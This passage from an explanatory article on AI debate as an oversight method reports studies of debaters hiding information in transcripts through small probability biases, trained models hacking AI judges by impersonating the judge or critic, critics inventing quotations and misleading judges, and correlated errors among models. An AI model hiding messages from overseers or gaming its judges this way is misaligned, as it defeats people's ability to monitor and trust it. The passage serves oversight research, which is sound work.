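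Holland and colleagues measure the effect using an existing debate protocol with cross-examination. Alice claims that a long computation, some of whose steps depend on chance or human judgement, will probably end in "yes". Each step produces a 0 or a 1, and she states the probability of a 1. Bob accepts her number or challenges it. If he challenges it, the judge estimates the probability for that step from fresh samples. Alice loses if her number differs from the judge's by at least 1/(4*d*), and wins otherwise. Here *d* reflects how sensitive the final result is to small errors, and is at least 150 in their theorems.

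Alice now adds a small amount Δ to every number if the hidden fact is true and subtracts it if the fact is false. If Δ is below 1/(16*d*), her chance of winning against an honest Bob stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the computation's true probability of ending in "yes". Bob has no reason to stop her, because he will almost certainly lose if he challenges such a small error.

Meanwhile, the information that the transcript reveals about the hidden fact grows over *T* steps at least in proportion to Δ²*T*, up to a fixed share of the initial uncertainty. A larger Δ reveals the information faster, but if Δ is too large, Bob's challenges succeed and Alice loses. With *d* at 150, Alice is safe only for Δ up to 1/2400, and at that value Δ²*T* reaches 1 only after about 5.8 million steps. No debate between people would last that long, but one about an AI system's work on a long task might.

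Even if Bob's challenge succeeds and he wins the game, it may not stop the leak. The challenge shows the judge Alice's exact number, and for most values of Δ, a reader who knows how she calculated that number can identify the hidden fact from it alone.

The theorem measures how much a reader could learn, not what the judge comes to believe, so it doesn't prove that Alice could persuade anyone about the maintenance. The hidden fact may also be harmless, but the same method could carry a more dangerous message past an honest opponent. Holland and colleagues point out that organisations may keep transcripts for audits or reuse them elsewhere.

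Their partial remedy gives Bob another way to object. He may claim that Alice's last *W* numbers have drifted in one direction. The judge then estimates the probabilities of all *W* steps and averages their differences from Alice's. Random errors mostly cancel in this average, while a constant bias remains. Bob wins if the average is at least 1/(4*d*√*W*) in either direction. With this rule, Alice wins at most one game in 150 if her bias is 1/(*d*√*W*) or more. If she is unbiased and her claim is true, she still wins at least three games in five.

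The remedy requires a lot of work from the judge. Alice was safe with any bias below 1/(16*d*), and the window length *W* must exceed 256 for the new guarantee to cover any of that range. At that length, a drift challenge takes about 560 times as many samples as an ordinary one. Halving the smallest bias the guarantee covers requires a window four times as long.

Alice could also signal without a constant drift. She could add Δ on odd steps and subtract it on even ones if the fact is true, and do the reverse if it is false. The errors would cancel out in the average, but a reader who knew the pattern would learn just as much. Holland and colleagues claim only to limit the strategy they studied, not to keep transcripts free of hidden information.

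Buhl and colleagues also worry that a research paper could contain only true claims and still mislead through its framing. A debate about whether the paper contains untrue claims would not catch this. Debating the agent's individual actions would reduce the risk, but they think other methods may be needed to catch individually harmless errors that add up to harm. *Unexploitable search* calls the general difficulty the exploitable search problem. Tasks such as coding and research advice have many acceptable solutions, and a misaligned system could use its choice among them for its own ends over time. The paper proposes another zero-sum game, designed so that at equilibrium the system doesn't exploit this freedom.

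### A debate about the debate

If one game can make up for the gaps in another, a second debate could address whether anyone attacked the first, or whether the first debate's rules leave room for abuse. Kovařík and Carey objected that such a debate may be harder to judge than the original question. It would also need its own judge, payoffs, training procedure and code.

If a second debate uses the same judge and code as the first, an attack on them affects both. Suppose Alice has changed the scoring program so that both sides always win. Bob can ask for a debate about the change, but if the same program scores that debate, he wins whether he reveals the change or denies it. A separate judge and code for the second debate would make Alice's task harder, because she would need two attacks. But someone would still have to ask whether she attacked the second debate, and a third debate on that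 question would have a judge and code that she could attack too.

A debate about an ordinary question also moves from one dispute to another, but each is smaller than the last. The vacation debate narrows to how long expedited passport service takes, which the judge can look up. Debates about debates don't get smaller, because each is a complete system with as many parts to attack as the debate it is about.

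Repeating the debate has a similar limit. Buhl and colleagues propose having a checker model debate an agent's finished paper *n* times and using the paper only if it passes every time. If a bad paper had a 10% chance of passing each debate, and the debates were independent, its chance of passing three would be 0.1%. But if it passes because someone has altered the scoring program, it will pass all three.

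The regress stops only when someone settles a question without another debate. In the protocol that Holland and colleagues study, the judge settles a challenge with fresh samples that neither debater supplies. If the attack is on the code, an engineer could compare the running program with a copy that the debaters have never been able to change. Bob's report would still help by showing the engineer where to look, but his reward would have to come from outside the program he says was attacked.

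## Do different AI systems make different mistakes?

A debater can report a lie or an attack only after noticing it. If neither debater knows that the passport office has suspended its expedited service, a larger prize for winning won't help, because payoffs only change how debaters use what they already know. The traveller can miss the trip even when both debaters are honest and play as well as possible, with the game at equilibrium.

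Competition helps with flaws that a debater could find by looking harder. If Bob can consult the passport office's website, the chance of winning gives him a reason to check it, and after enough debates he may learn to ask whether any service he relies on still exists. But training can't reinforce an objection that neither debater ever makes. Both might miss a flaw because neither would doubt the service, or because both would misread the notice about it in the same way. The value of a second debater therefore depends on whether it misses different flaws from the first.

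### The arithmetic of shared errors

For example, if two checkers each miss 10% of flaws, and they miss them independently, 1% of flaws (10% × 10%) will get past both.

Now suppose that 6% of flaws are invisible to every checker of one lineage, meaning models that have a base model and training data in common. Each checker still misses 10% in total, but 6 of those 10 percentage points are the same for all of them. The other 4 points come from the 94% of flaws that the lineage can see. The share that two checkers both miss is

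0.06 + 0.94 × (0.04/0.94)² ≈ 0.062.

| Number of checkers | All miss the flaw, if misses are independent | All miss the flaw, if 6% are invisible to the lineage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 6.2% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 6.01% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 6.00% |

The second checker already removes 3.8 of the 4 percentage points that extra checkers of this lineage can ever remove.

Researchers often express this dependence as a correlation, which is 0 when errors are independent and 1 when two systems always fail together. For the two checkers of one lineage it is about 0.57. A standard formula converts an average correlation *ρ* among *n* checkers into an effective number of independent ones:

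*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

At this correlation, ten checkers supply about as much independent evidence as 1.6, and no number of them can supply more than about 1.75.

The same correlation can arise without any invisible flaws if some flaws are much harder to spot than others. When difficulty follows a beta distribution, a common way to model such variation, about 2% of flaws get past all ten checkers instead of 6%, with the same miss rate and correlation. Adding checkers of the same lineage is then worthwhile, though it helps far less than adding independent ones. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher has to measure how often every checker in a large group misses the same flaw.

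### Programs that failed together

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams separately write programs to the same specification, and the system uses the output that most of the programs agree on. This improves reliability to the extent that the programs fail on different inputs.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs make different mistakes. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, for a simple anti-missile system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran each program on a million more tests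 and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already gone through several million.

Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst succeeded on 99% of the tests. But on 1,255 tests, two or more programs failed, including two tests on which eight failed. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply only about 126 such tests.

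The programs failed together because different programmers had independently made the same mistakes. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the programs used. Others forgot that three points lie on a straight line at two angles, zero and 180 degrees, and handled only one of them. Even the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with other programs.

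Knight and Leveson offer two explanations for shared mistakes, and both could also apply to AI. Some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people make mistakes in the same places. Compilers and tests may also catch unusual faults more easily, so the surviving faults are disproportionately common ones. Debate training could have a similar effect. Bob's criticism teaches Alice to avoid the errors he can see, so a growing share of her remaining errors are ones he misses.

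The experiment used one small problem and mostly inexperienced programmers. Some proponents of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and the researchers responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had concluded only that the method may be less reliable than it would be if the versions failed independently, not that it never works. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), people have started to experiment with the method again because language models make extra versions of a program easy to produce.

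### Shared errors among language models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong. On a public leaderboard with 71 models, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On another with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

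On the larger leaderboard, sharing a developer added about seven percentage points to this agreement, and sharing an architecture added about eight. These effects are small compared with the baseline, since unrelated models of average accuracy agreed about 40% of the time. More accurate models also agreed more often on their errors, even when they had different developers and architectures.

Models from different developers can also have an undisclosed connection. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between them. Using both models as checkers would in effect provide only one independent check.

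The chance figures assume that all wrong answers are equally likely. If one option is a well-known trap, unrelated models will make the same mistake. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) allowed for this by using other models' answers to estimate how likely each option was to be chosen. Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, pairs of models still shared more errors than chance predicts.

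Accuracy complicates the comparison too. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on most questions simply because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two models with the same accuracies would agree if they were independent. On four-option questions, two independent models with 90% accuracy would both be right 81% of the time and choose the same wrong option about 0.3% of the time, so they would agree on 81.3% of questions. If they actually agree on 90%, κ is (0.90 − 0.813)/(1 − 0.813), or about 0.46. Independent models score 0, and the maximum is 1. κ counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It also uses the probability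 each model gives to every option, not only its first choice.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, and their preliminary analysis suggests that changing the architecture may not be enough to avoid it. They used only multiple-choice questions, so the results may not carry over to the long arguments of a debate.

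Recent models fit the trend. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models to choose the better of two responses and compared their choices with reference labels. On 400 pairs of responses, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each matched the labels 91–93% of the time. But the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, almost the same as in the illustration above, and they made errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Together, the three provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Across all six frontier models in the study, the correlation between errors was 0.42 for models from different developers and 0.40 for Google's Gemini models.

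Some of this correlation may come from wrong labels. When a label is wrong, every judge who chooses correctly is marked as mistaken, so good judges appear to fail together. Suppose judges err independently on 5% of pairs and 3% of the labels are wrong. Their recorded errors would have a correlation of about 0.33, even though their real errors are uncorrelated. Hossain and colleagues found that adding wrong labels barely changed the correlation among ten weaker judges, but those judges already made so many errors that a few bad labels would have little effect. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right* (2026) also raises the possibility that some questions are flawed. In its small exploratory sample, GPT-4.1 and Claude confidently gave some of the same wrong answers, and on one question all four models agreed on an answer that differed from the official one.

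### When every model is wrong

Cases where every judge is wrong better indicate how many flaws a whole group misses. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine AI judges were wrong on 51 items (5.1%). Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The rate is close to the 6% in the illustration, though wrong labels could again account for some of it.

A larger group did better in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026). For just 1.6% of the questions, none of the 15 models was right, while the best single model failed on 9.5%. A majority vote did worse, failing on 15.7%, because models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong answer.

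This gap matters for debate because a single debater who knows the right answer can win without a majority, if it can prove its case to the judge. Debate between different models might therefore recover some of the correct answers that a majority vote loses. The Colombian study argues that no rule for combining answers can do this without outside supervision, and that improvements must come from better models or from grounding the answers in sources. A debater can supply that grounding by pointing to the text of a law, but not by merely asserting the right answer.

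### Traits that pass between related models

Models of the same lineage can also become more alike through training data that seems unrelated to the traits they come to share. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment with open models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026).

The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any output containing anything but numbers and separators, and use the rest to train a "student", which is the same model without the instruction. After training, the student sometimes becomes much more likely to say "cat" when asked for its favourite animal. One explanation is that the model's preferences and its choices of numbers depend on some of the same weights, so learning to imitate the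 teacher's numbers also shifts the preferences.

The same thing could happen to a separate critic that a developer builds from Alice's base model and trains on her transcripts. The critic could pick up one of Alice's preferences, even if a person read every transcript and found nothing suspicious. It would then be less likely to object when that preference affects her answers. In self-play, no transfer is needed because both debaters use the same weights.

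But Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. It appeared when they used LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of added weights, and disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the instruction at the start of the conversation. In one experiment, the student's answers mentioned wolves about 50% of the time when this instruction matched the one in training and 13% of the time without it, compared with 9% before training.

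These experiments involved small models and harmless preferences. Cloud and colleagues found a stronger and more consistent effect in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so it isn't clear whether the same limits apply there. Developers therefore have reason to test a critic of the same lineage for inherited traits, because reading its training data isn't enough.

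### Discussion among copies

Copies of one model don't always give the same answer, because models choose their words partly at random. Discussion could therefore correct accidental slips even if it can't supply missing knowledge. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (Li, Liu and Yuen, 2026) tested this with panels of three copies of the same model. Each copy answered a multiple-choice question alone, then discussed the question with the others and revised its answer over three rounds. The panel gave the majority's answer, and there was no judge or reward for winning.

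In 6,925 discussions, a correct majority turned into a wrong one 253 times. More than half of these collapses began in the first round. Corrections were more common than collapses. The 6,525 discussions that used locally run models had 804 corrections and 251 collapses, so discussion raised accuracy by about 8.5 percentage points.

Discussion can correct some answers and make others wrong while barely changing overall accuracy. The majority answer among three copies of the model GLM-4.6 was correct on 152 of 200 questions before discussion and on 151 afterwards. The discussions changed six majority answers from correct to wrong and five from wrong to correct. On the other 43 questions where the majority started out wrong, it stayed wrong. All three copies may have lacked the same knowledge on some of these, although the counts alone can't show this.

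The models also responded differently to disagreement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama-3.1-8B revised their answers about equally often, but Llama lost 8.5% of its correct majorities, compared with about 2% for Sonnet.

Li and colleagues also tested whether discussion was necessary, in a follow-up where each copy reconsidered its answer without seeing the others. When ties counted as wrong, reconsidering alone was 1.4 to 4.8 percentage points less accurate than discussion. When ties earned partial credit, discussion ranged from 1.6 points more accurate to 0.4 points less accurate. Much of the advantage of discussion therefore came from breaking ties.

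A zero-sum debate should be less prone to this kind of collapse, because a debater who gives in loses. But rewarding debaters for holding out doesn't help when both copies start with the same wrong answer.

### What a different lineage adds

If Bob comes from another developer, his training data may include the notice about the passport service. He is also less likely to share faults that come from Alice's weights or her developer's fine-tuning. Because he isn't her copy, he can't assume she will make the same decision he does, which makes a pact of silence harder to sustain.

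Goel and colleagues found a similar benefit when they trained stronger models on labels from weaker ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The stronger model improved more on tasks where the two had made different mistakes. This relationship was weaker, but still present, after they accounted for the difference in accuracy.

A checker from another lineage can be useful even if it is less capable. In the illustration, adding a second checker of the same lineage reduced the share of flaws that went unnoticed from 10% to 6.2%. An unrelated checker would reduce it further if it missed fewer than about 62% of flaws. One that missed 40%, for example, would reduce the share to 4%.

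Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of frontier models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of small open-weight models, which anyone can download. Adding five open-weight judges to six frontier judges raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but it did not always make the majority vote more accurate. On one dataset, a majority of all eleven judges was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On another, the mixed group did better, at 71.3% against 68.0%.

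In a debate, a weak critic will make more false objections, which the judge has to separate from the real ones. A weaker Bob might also notice a flaw that a copy of Alice would miss, then lose the argument about it. Two frontier models from different developers would be closer in strength, but these are the models whose errors overlap most.

It is hard to say how much mixing models would improve debate overall, because Kenton and colleagues used one model for both roles, and Li and colleagues ran mixed panels only as feasibility checks.

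Some errors would remain whatever mix of AI systems is used, because different developers train their models on much of the same public text, and the models can inherit the same gaps and misconceptions. This may be why four models gave the same wrong answer to 172 of 3,000 questions about the world's writing systems in *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026). *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically 0.1 to 0.3, but those figures come from earlier research, so the comparison is rough.

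Common training methods might also make models more alike, but the evidence is mixed. Goel and colleagues saw a stronger trend towards similar mistakes in models trained to follow instructions. But when Hossain and colleagues briefly trained three small models with GRPO, the correlation between the models' errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15.

Models from several companies could also learn the same bad habit from human raters, if the raters at each company reward a confident tone or overlook the same kind of mistake. This is plausible, but none of these studies measured it. Using a model from a new lineage also would not help if the task itself is misleading, as the geometry problem was for Knight and Leveson's programmers.

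Measuring how models differ is a better way to choose checkers than going by who developed them. Tieman and Markou compared models by compressing their written answers. If two answers compress much better together than separately, they have patterns in common. The average score for shared errors, where 0 is chance, was 0.167 among the pairs whose answers were most alike in this sense and 0.086 among the least alike. Differences in what the answers meant had almost no effect on their own, so two models that seem to have different opinions may still make the same mistakes.

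Hossain and colleagues recommend checking directly for shared mistakes on a small set of trusted examples, and their own methods needed about 100 examples. If models of one lineage could not detect 6% of flaws, a representative sample of 100 known flaws would include about six of the flaws they miss. But a developer who used those models to find flaws for the sample would leave out those six.

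## What happens when the judge is also an AI?

The judge may still catch a flaw that both debaters miss or agree not to mention. A traveller who has heard that the expedited passport service is suspended will reject Bali whatever Alice and Bob say. But a language model acting as the judge may have learned from the same outdated documents as the debaters. It also has its own weaknesses, which the debaters can learn to exploit.

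### Why developers use AI judges

People are too slow and expensive to judge the number of debates that training requires. In *RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained debaters on competition mathematics, with 512 debates in each training step. They estimate that 100 steps, which need 51,200 verdicts, cost about $250. Liu and colleagues paid each of their human judges at least $4.50 for about 15 minutes' work. At that rate per verdict, the judging alone would cost about $230,000 and take 12,800 hours.

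Researchers also use AI judges as stand-ins for people. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, did this to save money and time in a study that made about five million calls to language models. Debate had mixed results when the judge could see the same information as the debaters, and the study did not train the debaters. In the 2026 training experiments, the AI judge is more than a stand-in, because developers may use such a judge in practice. Wells and colleagues suggest that developers may even want to use their most capable model as the judge, after fine-tuning it to agree with people on a small collection of debates.

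### How a judge's errors become a training target

Suppose a judge accepts 95% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones. A model that is right 70% of the time gets 75.5% of its solutions accepted. Now suppose that adding "I have checked this result twice" raises the judge's acceptance of wrong solutions to 90%. The model's acceptance rate rises to 93.5%, although it solves no more problems than before. Without the phrase, it would have to be right almost 98% of the time to reach that rate. Training that rewards accepted solutions strengthens whatever gets them accepted, and adding the phrase is much easier to learn than solving that many more problems.

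Asking an AI judge several times doesn't remove its systematic biases. Kenton and colleagues (2026) take eight votes on each debate, which averages out random variation in the judge's verdicts, but a phrase that systematically sways the judge will sway most of the eight votes.

Kenton and colleagues also conclude that convincing a judge generalises more easily than solving mathematics, perhaps because a model can exploit the same weakness in the judge on every question, while mathematical skills are more specific. When they trained on only a fifth of their problems, a model rewarded for matching the known answers did much better on the problems it had practised than on new ones. The gap was smaller for a model rewarded by the judge.

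Better judges have fewer weaknesses, but not none. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that a small Qwen model reversed its verdict 32% of the time when the two answers it was comparing swapped places, while stronger MiniMax models did so 12–15% of the time. A measure of bias towards answers with harmless padding fell from 0.55 to about 0.13. In their blog post, Kenton and colleagues say that a model trained alone against an AI judge learned to hack it in every setup they tried. They suspect that, with strong enough training, a model will find the flaws in any fixed judge, however intelligent, unless something else in the training prevents it.

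### Judges that favour their own kind

AI judges also tend to favour their own answers. Zheng and colleagues described this "self-enhancement bias" in 2023, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, lists it among the known failures of AI judges that are relevant to debate. The preference seems to extend to similar models, since Goel and colleagues found in 2025 that AI judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own, even after accounting for the models' accuracy.

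Some of this may be shared error rather than favouritism. If the judge works through a problem and makes the same mistake as Alice, it will reach her answer and treat the agreement as confirmation.

When both debaters are copies of one model, a judge's bias toward that model's style helps them equally. The bias matters more if Bob comes from another developer, which is the obvious way to keep him from sharing Alice's blind spots. If the judge is from Alice's model family, it may then favor her arguments for reasons unrelated to the question. A judge from a third family would avoid this particular source of bias.

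Debate experiments usually take the debaters and the judge from the same model family. Kenton and colleagues used two versions of Gemini 2.5, and Elasky and colleagues kept to a single family in each of their five pairings. These designs don't isolate self-preference, so its effect on debate verdicts is unknown.

### Can a critic protect the judge?

The 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues is the most direct test of debate as a defence against judge hacking. In it, Alice and Bob compete for the judge's eight votes on Alice's solution. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, solves about two thirds of the problems on its own. The debating model starts slightly below that level but soon passes it, so a weaker model ends up supervising a stronger one.

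| What supplied the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| The judge, with Alice alone | 72.6% |
| The judge, with Bob as critic | 74.7% |
| The known answers | 77.3% |

Adding Bob closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the known answers. This result comes from three training runs without Bob, four with him, and one with the known answers. The researchers put the probability that debate reached the higher peak at 99.9%, but they admit this is overconfident because their calculation treats attempts at the same problem as independent.

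Comparing peak accuracies also favors the method without Bob. Its accuracy fell after the peak, so a developer would have to stop at the right moment, which requires checking accuracy against known answers. The choice of when to stop mattered less with debate.

The judge also did better with Bob in the game. Kenton and colleagues found that its Matthews correlation coefficient fell steadily when Alice trained alone, but stayed stable for much longer when Bob was included. The coefficient is 1 when every verdict is right and about 0 when the verdicts are no better than chance. Accuracy alone can hide a failing judge. If 75 of 100 solutions are correct, a judge that accepts 74 of those and 24 of the 25 wrong ones gives the right verdict 75% of the time, but its coefficient is only 0.08 because it barely distinguishes right solutions from wrong ones.

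Transcripts from the runs without Bob show that Alice was winning by inserting comments in which she pretended to be the judge or Bob. By 30% of the way through training she did this in about 90% of her solutions, and by 60% in almost all of them. She also wrote in an authoritative tone and declared some problems flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With Bob as critic, Alice still took shortcuts and occasionally blamed the problem, but she didn't develop the same set of tricks, for reasons the researchers don't fully understand.

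Other ways of helping the judge did not work as well. Showing it two solutions and asking for the better one led to faster hacking, and making Alice number her steps lowered her peak accuracy.

### When the critic attacks the judge

The game gives the judge no protection from Bob, whose role is to protect it from Alice. According to the blog post by Kenton and colleagues, Alice's accuracy collapsed in the early runs without a word limit, when Bob's long critiques won almost every round.

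The researchers could not have identified the cause from the debaters' rewards alone. If Bob wins almost every round, he may be fooling the judge, or Alice may be getting almost every problem wrong. The researchers could tell which was happening, and that the rules needed repair, because they had the correct answers. If the answers had been unknown, they would have had to find the problem by reading transcripts, and they might have concluded that Bob was an excellent critic.

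The limit on length worked because it changed Bob's reward, but asking him to behave better had no lasting effect. His usual instructions described him as an "Honest Broker" who should confirm correct solutions and point out only important flaws. He often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, because he got more reward when the judge rejected Alice's solution. He learned the same habits under instructions that told him to argue against her.

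But the word limit also restricts good criticism. Bob may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error, and a judge who never reads the full explanation may miss the error. Kenton and colleagues consider judge hacking the default outcome of debate training with current models unless the rules restrain the players.

They found more of it when they weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words. Bob invented quotations and claimed that Alice had misread the question, and the judge often believed him. Giving Alice a rebuttal raised her accuracy almost to the level she had reached with the stronger judge and no rebuttal. She won back the judge with calm explanation, but also with capital letters and accusations against Bob.

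Wells and colleagues saw a critic learn something similar on an easier set of mathematics problems. In the longer version of their game, the critic spoke last. It learned to say that a solution appeared correct, wait for the other debater's reply, and then call the solution wrong in its final turn, when nobody could answer. After about 50 training steps with a weak judge, its verdicts became much less reliable, mostly because it rejected more correct solutions. A stronger judge declined in the same way, but more slowly.

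Even so, the solutions kept getting better, probably because training compares several attempts at the same problem. Suppose the critic is so persuasive that the judge accepts only 30% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones. If half of the attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.2. Correct attempts still average 0.1 above this and wrong ones 0.1 below, so training favours correct solutions even though the judge rejects most of them. The benefit disappears only when the critic makes the judge reject both kinds equally often.

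These findings come from only one run of each setup, so they are weaker evidence than Google DeepMind's results. Kenton and colleagues also point out that the other team's model could already solve most of its problems, which they think led the team to restrict the model's reasoning artificially. Critics learned to exploit the judge in both experiments, but the amount of damage differed, and the word limit may be part of the reason.

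Wells and colleagues suggest penalising a critic when its opponent shows that an objection is spurious, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time. They don't know whether these changes would produce a sound game or whether subtler failures would keep appearing. Either way, people would have to notice each failure and change the rules.

If a developer no longer needs the critic after training, a dishonest critic may be tolerable. Kenton and colleagues compare Bob to a defence attorney who argues his hardest regardless of guilt, and they keep only Alice's first answer when they use the model. This is reasonable if the only aim is to produce good answers, but it works poorly for detecting faults in the debate, which requires Bob's warnings to be trustworthy.

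### Would the judge believe a true report?

Kenton and colleagues also trained Bob with the known answers to find out what limited him. He learned to classify Alice's solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The judge's first verdict may be too hard to change, or its votes may be too noisy for Bob to learn from. This is discouraging for any plan that relies on debaters to report problems, because a debater can detect a fault and still fail to convince the judge.

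Elasky and colleagues examined more closely when judges benefit from a critic. They tested existing models, without training them, on 976 programming problems and 120 abstract puzzles. One model proposed an answer, and a critic chose whether to agree with it. They compared the judge's verdicts with its verdicts when only the proposer defended the answer. They scored the judge by macro-F1, which averages how well it identifies correct answers and wrong ones, so a judge gains little by accepting every answer.

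| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change in score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points, not significant |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points, not significant |

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims, for instance by running a counterexample through the proposed program. In the other two, the critic and judge were about equally good at this, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objection as testimony. These judges did much less checking of their own once a critic had spoken.

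Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, as the researchers acknowledge. The two conditions also held or failed together, so the experiment can't show which one matters more, and both may reflect how capable the models are. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a later report by the same researchers that adds mathematics problems, describes the pattern as a minimum level of ability for the judge.

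Where critics helped, they mostly stopped judges from accepting wrong answers, and judges rejected correct answers about as often as before. Wells and colleagues' critic had the opposite effect after training. An untrained critic may not yet have learned to exploit the judge, so a good result before training doesn't guarantee a good one afterwards.

### How much does competition contribute?

Debate is supposed to protect the judge because each side gains by exposing the other, but some of its benefit may come simply from a second opinion. Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals from their debates and found no measurable change in the judge's performance, so a single critique accounted for most of the improvement. An earlier experiment in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) found that debate training helped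 the judge, but that refutations didn't yet seem to play a role in its decisions. The trained debaters won partly by quoting more evidence from the text under discussion.

In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) imitated training by generating up to 20 attempts at each of ten programming questions and selecting those that did best with the judge. Without a critic, this raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy. Adding a critic removed the problem. Also selecting the most effective critiques brought only small, statistically insignificant gains.

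Kenton and colleagues report the opposite in preliminary runs. Using a critic that didn't learn was no better than having no critic, and sometimes worse. They conclude that Bob has to train alongside Alice. This makes sense if Alice can learn to get past a fixed critic, as she did a fixed judge. Ten questions and 20 attempts might not be enough to reveal this.

If a fixed critic turns out to be enough, developers could avoid much of the judge hacking by not rewarding the critic for winning. But they could no longer argue that competition drives debaters to find each other's faults, and the critic would find only the kinds of faults it could already detect.

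### Do people judge debates better?

Carro and colleagues had human and AI judges assess similar debates, collecting 507 human judgments in five conditions and more than 75,000 AI judgments. Human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% in the condition where each person judged the same claim before and after reading a debate. When people instead answered a related question that the debate had not covered, they were right 58.4% of the time, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from chance.

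People also had some idea of how reliable they were. Of the judges who read debates, 61.3% were right, but among the just over a quarter who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, 75.0% were right. A developer could use only the confident verdicts as rewards, although debaters might then learn to make judges feel confident.

After reading the debates, the AI judge GPT-5.2 improved its accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that change could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, dropped from 72.3% to 47.5%, which is no better than a coin toss.

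This doesn't show that people are better judges in general, because the stronger AI judges already knew most of the answers and had little room to improve, whereas about half of the people started with a false belief. The researchers tried to recreate this by instructing AI judges to hold true or false beliefs. For judges given a false belief, debate reduced Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1% but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 3.5% to 20.2%. A model instructed to hold a belief may not hold on to it in the way a person does, so the human and AI figures are hard to compare.

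The debaters had not trained against either kind of judge. People might be just as vulnerable to Bob if he had spent thousands of rounds learning what convinces them.

### Juries

If debaters can exploit one judge's errors, several judges with different errors might correct them. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris and colleagues showed in a 2026 analysis that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argued on theoretical grounds that diverse juries could reduce the risk.

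Carro and colleagues tested juries. When they combined people's answers after a debate and gave more weight to confident ones, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, the highest figure for any human method they tried. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not raise accuracy further.

Increasing a panel of AI judges from three to seven made no significant difference. Using a mix of models mattered more. After discussing the debate, seven judges from a mix of models improved their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, while the accuracy of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. In panels of three copies, a judge in the minority gave up a correct answer 25.8% of the time and a wrong answer only 17.7% of the time. In mixed panels of three, judges in the minority gave up wrong answers more often than correct ones. Requiring a unanimous verdict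 made panels of copies less accurate.

Each judge on the mixed panels also had a different personal background to imitate, so the benefit may not come entirely from using different models. Still, the results support the view that discussion among copies of the same model mainly makes them conform.

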